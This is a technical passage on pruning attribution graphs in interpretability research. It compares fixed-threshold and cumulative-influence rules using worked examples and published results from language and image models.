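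Logit nodes have no outgoing edges, so their influence is zero. Every edge into a logit would therefore score zero too, and pruning would disconnect the graph from the output. To prevent this, the algorithm replaces the logit's influence with its token's probability, which is the chance that the walk starts at that logit. *DifFRACT* uses the same influence matrix to trace a single feature in an image-generation model. It has no token probabilities to use, so it assigns the target feature a value of 1 when scoring the edges into that feature.

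The second cut keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total edge score. The algorithm rescales the inputs before this cut, so the 98% refers to influence in the smaller graph, and multiplying the two cuts' shares does not give the fraction of the original influence that remains.

With these settings, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, although both depend on the length of the prompt. Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes, because keeping a tenth of the nodes leaves roughly a hundredth of the possible connections between them. The edge cut then removes around four fifths of the edges left after the node cut while losing 2% of the influence, so most of those edges are very weak.

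Pruned graphs are often still large. Ameisen and colleagues report that one can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to interpret all at once, so they explore the graph in an interactive viewer and group features with similar roles into "supernodes".

### Details missing from the pseudocode

The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues has several problems if implemented line by line. The first is that it multiplies B by the vector of logit probabilities, even though B has targets in rows and sources in columns, as above. That product measures how strongly the logits influence each node, and since the logits influence nothing, every score is zero. Multiplying the transpose of B by the same vector gives the weighted average of logit rows that the paper describes in prose. The edge-pruning function contains the same error.

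The node-pruning function keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below the threshold, so it drops the node that crosses it. If the top three nodes carry 50%, 25% and 10% of the influence, the running totals are 50%, 75% and 85%. With a threshold of 80%, the code keeps the first two nodes. Hanna and Ameisen describe taking the smallest set of top nodes that reaches 80%, which would be all three. The two versions differ by at most one node, so the choice matters little in a graph with hundreds of nodes. The edge function in the pseudocode already keeps the edge that crosses its threshold. The code applies the node test to the sorted list, so an implementation also has to map the result back to the original node order.

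The pseudocode does not exempt any nodes from the first cut. Since logits have zero influence, they would rank last and be cut, leaving nothing from which to calculate the edge scores. A working implementation therefore has to keep them regardless of their score. Whether to exempt input tokens is less clear. They have influence and can be ranked with the features, but deleting a token removes the start of every path from it. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether code written by a language model is correct, describes token and logit nodes as optional in the pruned graph, included "if they survive pruning".

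The edge cut can also leave dangling nodes, which have lost all their incoming or all their outgoing edges. A feature's influence is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. A feature with 50 weak outgoing edges can therefore pass the node cut even if each edge is too weak to pass the edge cut. The feature then remains in the graph with no route to the output. Removing it may leave one of its inputs without an outgoing edge, so a full clean-up has to repeat until no dangling nodes remain. The pseudocode stops after the edge cut. The documentation for circuit-tracer, the library by Hanna and colleagues, lists the two thresholds but does not specify which nodes are exempt or how the software handles dangling ones. Node counts from different implementations may therefore differ slightly even at the same settings.

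### Completeness and replacement scores

Rescaling makes the surviving inputs look like the whole input, so the pruned graph needs a separate check on how much is missing. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, both based on the error nodes in the full graph. When they evaluate a pruned graph, they also count the deleted nodes as errors.

The graph completeness score measures how much of the input to each node comes from nodes that are neither errors nor deleted, giving more weight to influential nodes:

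completeness = Σ_t influence(t) × (1 − e(t)) / Σ_t influence(t)

Here t runs over the features and logits, e(t) is the share of t's scaled input that comes from error nodes, and each logit's influence is again its probability. This measure is unrelated to the completeness test of Marks and colleagues, which involves ablating the circuit.

The replacement score is the share of influence that leads all the way back to input tokens:

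replacement = token influence / (token influence + error influence)

In terms of the random walk, the replacement score is the chance that a walk ends at a token. The completeness score is the chance that a randomly chosen step lands on something other than an error node. A walk can hit at most one error node, because it stops there. If R is the replacement score and L is the average number of steps in a walk, then

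completeness = 1 − (1 − R) / L

Suppose walks take three steps on average and half of them end at an error node. The replacement score is 0.5, but the completeness score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. The completeness score counts the explained steps before an error, whereas the replacement score counts only walks that reach a token, so completeness is almost always higher. Pruning can only lower both scores, because walks can also stop early at each deleted node.

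The two scores can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of graphs. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs score nearly the same on completeness, but the CLT graph scores far better on replacement. The formula above implies that the average walk takes about two steps in the CLT graph and nearly three in the other graph. Errors make up a similar share of steps in both, but a longer walk is more likely to hit an error before it reaches a token.

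Both scores measure how much of the graph's own influence the researchers can trace through interpretable nodes, not whether the graph matches the language model's real mechanism. A graph could therefore score highly and still describe the wrong computation.

### What different shares keep

Ameisen and colleagues published graphs of one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, at four node thresholds:

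| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

On this prompt, influence is highly concentrated. The top 27 nodes carry about 70% of it, and it takes another 209 to reach 95%. Adding nodes also brings diminishing gains in completeness. Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises the completeness score by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04, which is about a tenth as much per added node.

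The table also shows that the threshold and the completeness score measure different things. At the default threshold of 0.8, the completeness score is 0.70, partly because retained error nodes count towards the 80% but against completeness. The two measures also have different denominators, since the threshold is a share of visits to nodes and completeness is a share of inputs weighted by influence.

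Ameisen and colleagues find that pruning can generally cut the number of nodes tenfold while reducing completeness by only 20%. The drop from 0.87 to 0.70 in the table is also about 20% in relative terms, but the graph shrinks only fourfold because the starting graph was already pruned.

None of these numbers shows that 0.8 is the natural cutoff. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary" and say they set them by hand to balance keeping important paths against keeping the graph readable. Marks and colleagues made much the same trade-off when they chose T_N. Unlike T_N, however, a share of influence has no units, so it can serve as a default across tasks.

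### Building only the influential part

For long prompts, building the full graph before pruning can take too much compute. One backward pass from a node gives the weights of all the edges into it, so the full graph requires one pass for every active feature. Most of these passes are for nodes that pruning later removes.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore also describe an adaptive method that builds the graph backwards from the output:

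1. Run backward passes from the logits to find the edges into them.
2. Calculate influence on the graph so far, treating every unexplored node as an error node, so that paths stop there.
3. Run backward passes from the k unexplored nodes with the most influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of explored nodes reaches a target.

The method works because a node's influence depends only on the part of the graph between it and the output. Once the algorithm has explored a node, it has all of that node's incoming edges, and the scaled weights in its row of A are final. Exploring more nodes can add paths but can't weaken existing ones, so the estimated influence of an unexplored node is a lower bound that can only rise.

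The method can miss a node that acts through many weak intermediaries. Suppose 100 features each have an influence of 0.001 and get all their input from the same early feature. The early feature has an influence of 0.1, but its estimated influence stays at zero until the algorithm explores some of the 100. If the algorithm reaches its target first, the early feature never enters the ranking.

Hanna and Ameisen used a limit of 7,500 features, which is also the default in circuit-tracer. At 235 active features per token, the rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a prompt would exceed this limit at around 32 tokens. Hanna and Ameisen updated the influence scores periodically. Tracing a prompt took seconds on the smallest Qwen-3 model they studied (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter model.

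### How the defaults spread

Anthropic (2025) released the method as open-source software on 29 May 2025, two months after the paper by Ameisen and colleagues. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work, in collaboration with Decode Research. The release included a graph viewer on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, where people can trace a prompt without writing code.

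The circuit-tracer software defaults to 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, but its developers also use other values. In their paper on the library, Hanna and colleagues use 0.8 and 0.95 in a code example. The paper also links to two annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B on Neuronpedia, with the pruning threshold set to 0.6 for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas and 0.7 for a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan.

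Other projects have adopted the pruning method along with the library. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a package for training CLTs, passes its trained transcoders to circuit-tracer, which computes and prunes the graphs. Hanna and Ameisen kept both default shares in their study of planning.

*CodeCircuit* builds a graph for each line of generated code, prunes it at a node threshold of 0.8, and uses statistics of the pruned graph to judge whether the code is correct. These include the number of surviving features and error nodes, their average influence, and the total influence of the surviving error nodes. A different threshold would change all of these statistics, so a choice that Ameisen and colleagues made for readability also affects the data used to predict correctness.

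*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) also starts from a cumulative-influence threshold, then automates the grouping of features into supernodes. Its software tests each feature on several related prompts, labels it by where it is active, and merges features with the same label and role.

For the Dallas question, 1,182 features passed their cut, and the software placed 458 of them into eight supernodes. Birardi and Paulo compared this graph with one that a person had annotated by hand for the same prompt:

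| Graph | Grouped features | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grouping | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human annotation | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The 21 features chosen by hand have a completeness score of 0.70, so they account for most of the input to the important nodes in their own subgraph. But their replacement score is only 0.30, because most of the influence can't be traced back to the prompt without leaving those features. The automatic version has more than 20 times as many features and scores 0.13 higher on completeness and 0.23 higher on replacement.

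In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) change the rule by applying a cumulative threshold to each node separately. They aim to correct outdated facts in a language model by editing only the features that produce the old answer. They calculate B with the same formula, but for each target they rank all the nodes that have a path to it, rescale the scores, and keep the top sources up to a set share. They then remove any node that no longer has an outgoing edge.

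Ameisen and colleagues multiply each edge by its target's influence on the output, so they rarely keep the inputs to an unimportant feature. SCAN keeps the main inputs to every target, however little the target affects the output. An unimportant feature can therefore stay in the graph with all its main inputs, as long as it is a major input to some other node.

SCAN also scores a connection by all the paths between two nodes, including indirect ones. If u affects v only through k, the entry for u in v's row of B is still positive, so u can rank among the main sources of v without a direct link. The edge score of Ameisen and colleagues uses A for the connection itself and B only for the target's influence on the output. An edge with a direct weight of zero therefore scores zero, however strongly u affects v by other routes.

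## One small graph pruned both ways

The published circuits differ in more than their pruning rules, so an invented graph is the simplest way to compare the rules alone. The graph in this section has two input tokens (T1 and T2), four features (A, B, C and D) and one output logit (L). It covers a single prompt, so there is nothing to average, and it has no error nodes.

The weights of the edges into each node add up to its value:

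| Node | Incoming edges | Value |
|---|---|---|
| D | T2: 5 | 5 |
| A | T1: 3, D: 1 | 4 |
| B | T2: 2, D: 2 | 4 |
| C | T2: 1 | 1 |
| L | A: +4, B: −3, C: +1 | 2 |

D feeds both A and B, and these push L in opposite directions.

### Opposite effects that cancel

Marks and colleagues score a node by how much an output measure changes when the node takes a different value. Here the measure is L, the different value is zero, and a positive effect means the node raises L. Their formula gives the opposite sign for zero ablation, but this doesn't affect a cut on absolute values.

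A, B and C connect only to L, so their effects are their edge weights: +4, −3 and +1. D works through A and B. It supplies 1 of A's 4 units and 2 of B's 4 units, so its effect is

(1/4 × 4) + (2/4 × −3) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5

A node threshold of 0.75 keeps A, B and C and deletes D. The two edges out of D have effects of +1 and −1.5, so both would pass a threshold of 0.75, but deleting D removes them too. In the pruned graph, A's only source is T1 and B's only source is T2, so the graph no longer shows that A and B have a common cause. An effect is a signed sum over paths, so a fixed threshold can delete a strongly connected node whose contributions offset each other.

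### The same features ranked by influence

Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge before doing anything else. The edges into L then have weights of 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 8, so A has an influence of 4/8, B of 3/8 and C of 1/8. D supplies a quarter of A's input and half of B's:

influence(D) = (0.5 × 0.25) + (0.375 × 0.5) = 0.3125

The four influences add up to 1.3125. Ranking the features alone gives:

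| Feature | Effect on L | Influence | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | 0.5 | 38% |
| B | −3 | 0.375 | 67% |
| D | −0.5 | 0.3125 | 90% |
| C | +1 | 0.125 | 100% |

The smallest set that reaches 80% is A, B and D. The fixed cut also keeps A and B, but it keeps C instead of D. With both tokens kept, the 98% edge cut removes no edges, because even the weakest remaining edge, from D to A, accounts for 6% of the total edge score.

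D ranks above C because the absolute values of its contributions, +1 and −1.5, sum to 2.5, and 2.5/8 is 0.3125. The match is exact here because all the inputs to A and B are positive. Influence measures how much passes through a node, whereas opposite contributions cancel in an effect.

The variant that sets negative weights to zero produces a third result. It removes the edge from B to L, so B has no influence, although its effect is the second largest in the graph. The scaled weights into L become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for C. D now influences L only through A, so its influence is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the same as C's. A plus either C or D makes up 83% of the total influence, and which of the two stays depends on how the software orders tied nodes.

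Each of the main rules does better on the measure closest to its own score. To compute faithfulness, set the deleted features to zero and divide the resulting value of L by the original 2. For the replacement score, find the share of influence that still reaches a token without passing through a deleted feature:

| Features kept | L | Faithfulness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (fixed cut) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
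| A, B, D (influence) | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The fixed threshold comes closer to the ideal faithfulness of 1, but cumulative-influence pruning gets the higher replacement score. If a comparison reported only one of these measures, the choice of measure would decide which rule looked better.

### When a cancelling node belongs in the graph

Whether D should stay depends on what the graph is meant to explain. Suppose L is the difference between the logits of two answers, with A promoting one answer and B the other. D then raises both logits by similar amounts, so it adds little to an explanation of the model's choice, much like the features that promote both "a" and "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments. Deleting D also changes L by only 0.5, which makes it a poor target for changing the output.

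Using a logit difference as the target does not remove a feature like D from an influence ranking. If D connected directly to the target, its effects on the two answers would mostly cancel within a single edge. But D acts through A and B, so each edge counts at full strength.

D does belong in the graph if the question is why A and B are active, or what would happen if part of the computation changed. Setting B to zero, for example, changes D's effect from −0.5 to +1. The balance can also break without direct intervention on B. The features in Ameisen and colleagues' work use JumpReLU, an activation function that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. If B's threshold were 2.5, removing D would lower B's input from 4 to 2 and switch B off. L would then rise from 2 to 4, four times the increase the linear calculation predicts.

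Near-cancellation also makes effects hard to estimate. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching can miss important nodes whose direct and indirect effects almost cancel, because a small error in estimating either effect can make the estimated total far too small. For D, if the path through B were estimated at −1 instead of −1.5, the estimated total would be 0.

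Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, re-estimates every node's effect and averages the absolute values. It recovered several nodes that the plain estimate had ranked much too low. Among the most underestimated of these nodes, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is strong evidence of cancellation. A third had no direct effect, so we can't tell from this ratio whether cancellation caused its low ranking.

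But GradDrop would not necessarily keep D. Suppose D, A and B sit in three different layers. The estimate is 0 when D's layer is blocked, 1.5 when A's is blocked and 1 when B's is blocked. The method divides the sum of the estimates by one less than the number of layers. In a three-layer model, D would score 2.5/2 = 1.25 and pass the threshold of 0.75. In a 24-layer model, blocking any of the other 21 layers leaves the estimate at 0.5, so D would score (2.5 + 21 × 0.5)/23, or about 0.57, and fail. The method protects against estimates that are wrongly close to zero, but it is not designed to keep nodes whose true effects cancel.

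Effects can cancel across prompts as well as paths. Unlike Marks and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each prompt before averaging. They made this choice because opposite effects often cancelled across prompts, and they describe the extent with a cancellation ratio:

1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|

The ratio is 0 when all the effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. For D's two paths, it is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how much their choice of average improved the results.

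Cancellation can also affect influence rankings, because it can happen before the algorithm takes absolute values. Each edge in an attribution graph sums contributions from many routes, through different attention heads and, in a CLT, through a feature's outputs at different layers. Contributions with opposite signs cancel in this sum.

Merging token positions has a similar result. Suppose C were one feature active at two positions, with edges of +3 and −2 to L. As separate nodes, the two would have a combined influence of 5/12, or about 0.42. Merged into one node with an edge of +1, they would have an influence of 0.125. *DifFRACT* merges positions by adding signed weights like this. It keeps a map of where each feature is active, but the map does not restore the edge weight lost to cancellation. Cancellation did not appear to be the main limitation on the features it analysed, though this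 is a qualitative judgement.

### Who counts in the total

So far the 80% has referred to features alone. The published pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues ranks tokens too. T1 supplies three quarters of A's input, so its influence is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. T2 supplies half of B's input and all of the input to C and D:

influence(T2) = (0.375 × 0.5) + 0.125 + 0.3125 = 0.625

The total rises to 2.3125, and the ranking becomes:

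| Node | Influence | Running share |
|---|---|---|
| T2 | 0.625 | 27% |
| A | 0.5 | 49% |
| B | 0.375 | 65% |
| T1 | 0.375 | 81% |
| D | 0.3125 | 95% |
| C | 0.125 | 100% |

T2, A, B and T1 now add up to 81% of the total influence, so pruning removes D as well as C, even though nothing about D has changed. The tokens hold 43% of the total influence and use up much of the allowance that previously went to features.

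The tokens' share depends on the length of the paths. Each random walk backward from the output ends at one token or error node, so these end nodes together receive one visit per walk. If walks take 2.3 steps on average, as paths did in one CLT graph from Ameisen and colleagues, the end nodes receive about 43% of all visits. At 3.7 steps, the average in the matching per-layer graph, they receive about 27%. The same 80% setting therefore leaves a different share for features in the two graphs.

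Probe prompting, the method that Birardi and Paulo use to label and group features, ranks only features. Its first step, described in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), keeps the smallest set of features that reaches 95% of their total influence, typically reducing 600–5,000 features to 200–700. The 80% that Ameisen and colleagues use is a share of a different total, so the percentages alone are not enough to tell how much more of a graph the 95% threshold would keep.

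The total of 2.3125 in the example is also the average length of a path from L to a token. There are five paths. The three that avoid D have two edges each and carry 0.6875 of the probability, while the two through D have three edges each and carry 0.3125:

(2 × 0.6875) + (3 × 0.3125) = 2.3125

T2, A, B and T1 receive 81% of the visits, but only 56% of walks stay entirely among them. Setting C and D to zero lowers the logit L from 2 to 1.5, or 75% of its original value. Deleting only C would lower L further, to 1, because deleting D raises L by 0.5 and partly offsets the loss of C.

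Counting visits also lets a computation that is counted several times displace another from the pruned set. Suppose the dictionary represents A as a chain of three features, each passing its full activation to the next and each having an influence of 0.5, as A did. When only features are ranked, the chain and B have a combined influence of 1.875 out of 2.3125, or 81%, so D drops out of the set even though its influence is still 0.3125.

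Each of the three features in the chain has an effect of +4, so all three pass the fixed threshold. The graph has two more nodes and repeats the same effect three times, but the decisions about B, C and D stay the same.

### Changing the units

Multiplying the edges into L in the original graph by 10 makes them +40, −30 and +10, and D's effect becomes −5. The fixed cut at 0.75 then keeps all four features. Dividing the original weights by 10 gives effects of 0.4, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.05, and the cut deletes all four. The scaled weights into L are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 in every version, so the influence ranking does not change.

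The fixed cut's sensitivity to scale makes a threshold hard to reuse, but it is also informative. If other logits stay fixed, D's original effect of −0.5 changes the odds of L's token by a factor of about 1.65, and its new effect of −5 by a factor of about 148. D matters much more to the output after the multiplication, and only the fixed cut responds to this.

The influence ranking is fully independent of scale only because the example has one logit. With several logits, the tokens' probabilities weight the scores. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 73% and 27%. Multiplying both logits by 10 raises the first probability to more than 99.99%, and features that support only the second token lose nearly all their influence.

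### Adding weak features

Finally, add 100 features to the original graph, each with an edge of +0.02 to L and input only from the tokens. The absolute weights into L now add up to 10 instead of 8, so A, B and C have influences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. For D,

influence(D) = (0.4 × 0.25) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.25

The weak features have an influence of 0.002 each, or 0.2 together, and the total for all features is 1.25. A, B and D now reach only 76% of that total, so the 80% set must also include C, which brings it to 84%. C's effect is still +1, and its influence has fallen. It enters the set because the many weak features add to the total, which makes 80% harder to reach.

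The fixed cut still keeps A, B and C and deletes D, and it also deletes all 100 newcomers. The newcomers raise L from 2 to 4, so half of the logit now comes from features that both rules remove. The influence set holds 84% of the features' influence but reproduces only 50% of the logit. These shares differ because the ranking counts A and B as 7 in total, while their net contribution to L is only 1. The weak newcomers all push L in the same direction, so they make up a larger share of the logit than of the total influence.

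A longer tail changes the influence graph more drastically. With 400 weak features, the influences are:

| Features | Influence |
|---|---|
| A | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1875 |
| D | 0.15625 |
| C | 0.0625 |
| 400 weak features | 0.5 (0.00125 each) |

The total is 1.15625, and 80% of it is 0.925. The original four features supply 0.65625, so the rule must keep 215 of the weak features to supply the other 0.26875. Since all 400 are tied, the choice among them is arbitrary. The fixed cut still returns only A, B and C. That graph is readable, but it leaves out most of the logit, which is now 10. When influence is spread thinly, a fixed threshold keeps the graph small without showing how much is missing, whereas a share threshold lets the graph grow.

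Adding up the signed contributions that remain after pruning shows how much is missing. *DifFRACT* does this for its diffusion graphs. Before any cut, the contributions to a target feature add up exactly to the part of its input that depends on the image and prompt. *DifFRACT* first applies a fixed threshold to the size of individual edges, which drops "a long tail of small per-position contributions" and leaves a gap between the remaining sum and that input. Later influence pruning widens the gap, and the paper treats its size as a measure of quality. In the example with 100 weak features, the edges into L from the retained features would add up to 2 out of 4.

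Weak features may also explain a mistake. Image models sometimes give an object the colour of its neighbour. *DifFRACT* traced a feature for blue on the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup" and found a few features for red in its graph, with contributions 10 to 100 times weaker than the main ones. In a test on 16 prompts with five random seeds each, amplifying such features turned the blue object red in 25% of images and the surroundings red in 62.5%. This is evidence that the weak connections can carry the wrong colour, though amplifying a feature does not show how much it contributed at its original strength. A stricter cut of either kind could have removed those connections before they were tested.

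## How each rule changes the size and shape of a graph

The number of nodes left after a fixed cut depends on how strong the effects are. The number left after a cumulative-influence cut depends on how unevenly the influence is spread. With effects e₁, e₂, … and a threshold T, a fixed cut keeps

N = number of nodes with |eᵢ| ≥ T

With influences ranked I₁ ≥ I₂ ≥ … and a share θ, a cumulative cut keeps

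K = smallest k for which (I₁ + … + I_k) / (I₁ + I₂ + …) ≥ θ

If the k-th strongest node has an effect of 2/k, a fixed threshold of 0.1 keeps 20 nodes, and doubling every effect raises the number to 40. The number of nodes that cumulative-influence pruning keeps doesn't depend on scale, but it grows as influence spreads more evenly across nodes. An 80% cutoff keeps one node if that node holds 80% of the influence, and 80 nodes if 100 nodes hold equal amounts.

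The rules also differ when the dictionary is more finely divided. If every feature splits into two with half the effect each, the share rule keeps twice as many nodes. The fixed cut in the example still keeps 20, but they come from only ten original features.

### Graph sizes in an image model

*DifFRACT* reports graph sizes at each stage of a pipeline that uses both rules. It traces circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into an image in four denoising steps. The layers under study process 1,024 image patches and 512 text tokens in two parallel streams, which exchange information through attention. Each stream has its own MLPs, and the paper trains a transcoder for every MLP in the first 16 layers. A graph explains the input to one feature, called the target, at one position and one denoising step. The pipeline has five stages:

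1. A backward pass from the target gives the contribution of every possible source. The method keeps sources that contribute at least 0.001 in absolute value, and a source feature must also have an activation above 0.001.
2. The method estimates how much each discovered feature influences the target, then runs backward passes from the top 50 with the same threshold. It repeats this until it has used 1,000 passes.
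3. Features that never got a backward pass of their own give way to "truncation-error" nodes, which carry their summed contributions. Sums below 0.001 disappear.
4. All nodes for the same feature at different positions merge into one. Error nodes merge by layer and stream.
5. Within each stream, the method keeps the top nodes that carry 80% of the influence, then the top edges that carry 98% of the edge score. All error nodes stay.

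One graph takes about 40 minutes on an Nvidia H100 processor. The paper gives sizes for 86 targets, 51 in the image stream and 35 in the text stream. These are the medians:

| Stage | Image targets: nodes | Image targets: edges | Text targets: nodes | Text targets: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging positions | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
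| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

The limit of 1,000 backward passes mainly determines the number of features in these graphs, and the 0.001 threshold has little effect. No merged graph has more than 1,032 nodes. The 80% cumulative-influence cutoff reduces the node count from 900 to 310 for image targets, leaving about a third, and from 1,010 to 493 for text targets, leaving about half.

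*DifFRACT* explains the difference by saying that a few strong features hold most of the influence in the image stream, so the ranking reaches 80% quickly, while influence in the text stream is more even. This fits the way the rule works, but the paper's evidence is indirect. The explanation concerns the stream of the source features, whereas the counts group graphs by the stream of the target, and an image target can draw heavily on text features. The paper reports one measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when one value dominates. For the edge weights of the features that survive pruning, it is 0.52 in text and 0.49 in images, so the surviving text edges are slightly less even. This doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because the explanation is about influence before pruning.

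Some of the remaining nodes are error nodes, which no threshold removes, regardless of concentration. A target can have up to 15 layers below it, each with two streams and two kinds of error, so a pruned graph can contain up to 60 of these nodes.

The size of a pruned graph also depends on how long the search ran. On a separate set of 30 targets, raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 backward passes increased the average pruned graph from 317 to 652 nodes, with the share of influence kept still at 80%. A longer search finds more weak features, which add to the total influence, so it takes more nodes to reach 80% of it. The larger graphs agreed only slightly better with ablation experiments.

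Pruning removes a smaller share of the nodes in *DifFRACT* than in language models. Ameisen and colleagues start from all the active features and typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10. In *DifFRACT* the average factor is about 2.4, partly because the search has already left out most of the weak features before the 80% share applies.

### What each cut leaves out

Since the contributions to a target add up to its input before any cut, apart from a constant, *DifFRACT* can divide that input among the parts of the pruned graph and the two kinds of loss. The average percentages are:

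| Part of the target's input | All targets | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the graph | 61.6 | 46.1 | 84.1 |
| Error nodes | 19.3 | 30.1 | 3.5 |
| Image and text inputs to the model | 9.5 | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| Lost to the 0.001 threshold | 4.7 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Lost to pruning by share | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 |

Pruning removes more than half the nodes and about nine tenths of the edges but loses only 5% of the target's input on average. For image targets, error nodes account for more than twice as much as both losses together, so better transcoders would make those graphs more informative than looser thresholds would.

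The averages understate the loss because they keep the sign of each contribution, so removing positive contributions from one graph can offset removing negative ones from another. For text targets, the threshold loss averages 0.7% with signs but 5.1% in absolute terms. For image targets, the two figures are 7.5% and 7.9%, so nearly all the losses have the same sign. The gap in individual graphs can reach almost 30%.

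The accounting also covers only edges that lead directly into the target, so the percentages measure only how well the graph explains the last step of the computation. They don't change if pruning keeps an intermediate feature but deletes its main cause.

The paper also ran the pipeline on two other image models with the same settings, which shows what a fixed cut does when effects are weaker. The gap here is the absolute difference between the target's input and the contributions that remain, as a percentage of that input:

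| Model | Median size of the target's input | Average gap after the 0.001 threshold | Average gap after pruning by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell], image targets | 50.5 | 7.9% | 12.4% |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 11.8 | 25.1% | 27.7% |
| SD3.5-medium | 1.8 | 60.6% | 62.3% |

The threshold leaves out a similar absolute amount on FLUX.1[dev] (median 2.55) and FLUX.1[schnell] (median 3.10). But the total on FLUX.1[dev] is about a quarter of the size, so the loss is a much larger fraction of it. SD3.5-medium has even weaker features, and the target's input is below 2 in 45 of its 80 graphs. The share rule has no units, and the gap it adds is no larger on the models with weaker features. It adds 4.5 percentage points on FLUX.1[schnell], 2.6 on FLUX.1[dev] and 1.7 on SD3.5-medium.

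The target sets are not matched, so the table doesn't fully isolate the effect of the threshold. The graphs for the two additional models follow 20 targets through four noise levels, including levels at which some target features are barely active. Still, the same threshold can remove little of the explained quantity on one model and most of it on another.

### Balance between streams and layers

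Pruning by a single ranking over the whole graph can remove an entire stream. Suppose 50 image features each account for 1.9% of the influence and 100 text features each account for 0.05%, so the text stream has 5% of the total. Keeping the top-ranked features until they reach 80% of the influence retains 43 image features and no text features, and the pruned graph does not show that the prompt had any effect.

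*DifFRACT* avoids this by applying the 80% share to each stream separately. In the example, this keeps 40 image features and 80 text features. The graph still retains 80% of the total influence, but it has almost three times as many nodes, and two thirds of them belong to the less important text stream. The quota keeps that stream visible, but can make it look more important than it is to a reader who counts nodes.

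Real graphs can be this lopsided. Across 20 image targets, the text stream supplied an average of 89.9% of the absolute edge weight in the pruned graphs at the first denoising step and 5.4% at the last. A single ranking could plausibly have emptied the image stream early on and the text stream later. The paper bases its case for quotas on the layout of the graphs and does not measure what a single ranking would have removed.

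A quota for each stream does not protect individual layers. *DifFRACT* says that its quotas preserve a balanced view of both streams at every depth, but the ranking within each stream runs across all its layers. A layer with many weak features can lose all of them to a layer with a few strong ones. In the pruned FLUX.1[schnell] graphs, layer 2 of the image stream is nearly empty. For five targets at the last denoising step, it supplied 177 edges, compared with 14,123 in the matching FLUX.1[dev] graphs. The two models may use that layer differently, but the pruned graphs alone can't rule out that the ranking removed the layer's weak features from only the schnell graphs.

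Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, set a quota for each pair of layers. They study why a language model chose a wrong token over a better one, using the difference between the two tokens' logits as the output measure. Each node is the model's whole internal vector for one token at one layer, rather than a sparse feature. Each edge shows how much of the logit difference, called relevance, passes from one vector to another. Some of their inputs come from agent tasks averaging 12,374 tokens, so a single pair of layers can have more than 76 million possible edges.

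Tan and colleagues' method offers two ways to prune edges. One keeps every edge whose absolute relevance is above a fixed threshold. The other ranks the edges between each pair of layers and keeps the strongest ones that together carry a set share of that pair's relevance. They recommend the fixed threshold when relevance has a similar scale across layers, and the second rule when the scale varies. They give no measurements comparing the resulting graphs. In their experiments, they combined the rules, discarding nodes with an absolute relevance below 0.01 and keeping 85% of the edge relevance for each pair of layers.

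In their data for Qwen3-0.6B, the average relevance of the final token grew from 0.66 at the embedding layer to 18.85 at the last layer. An edge threshold of 0.1 would be 15% of the first figure but about 0.5% of the second, so it would prune the early layers much more heavily than the late ones. A share set for each pair of layers adjusts to this growth automatically.

The adjustment makes edges in different parts of the graph hard to compare. If one pair of layers carries a total relevance of 10 and another carries 0.1, the quota keeps 85% of each. The rule can therefore delete an edge of 0.05 between the first pair and keep an edge of 0.001 between the second. A surviving edge is strong relative to others between the same layers, but it may matter little to the output. The fixed node cut at 0.01 limits this problem by removing the weakest nodes in every layer, though it removes more where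 relevance is generally low.

### Early layers and underestimated effects

Early nodes can also disappear because a method such as attribution patching scores them too low. Suppose an early feature and a late feature each have a true effect of 0.15, and the method estimates the early one's effect at half that. The scores are 0.075 and 0.15, so a threshold of 0.1 keeps only the late feature. Lowering the threshold to 0.075 would recover the early feature, but it would also admit late features whose true effect is only 0.075.

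The faithfulness test of Marks and colleagues leaves the first third of the network intact, so a circuit could lack every important early feature and still score well.

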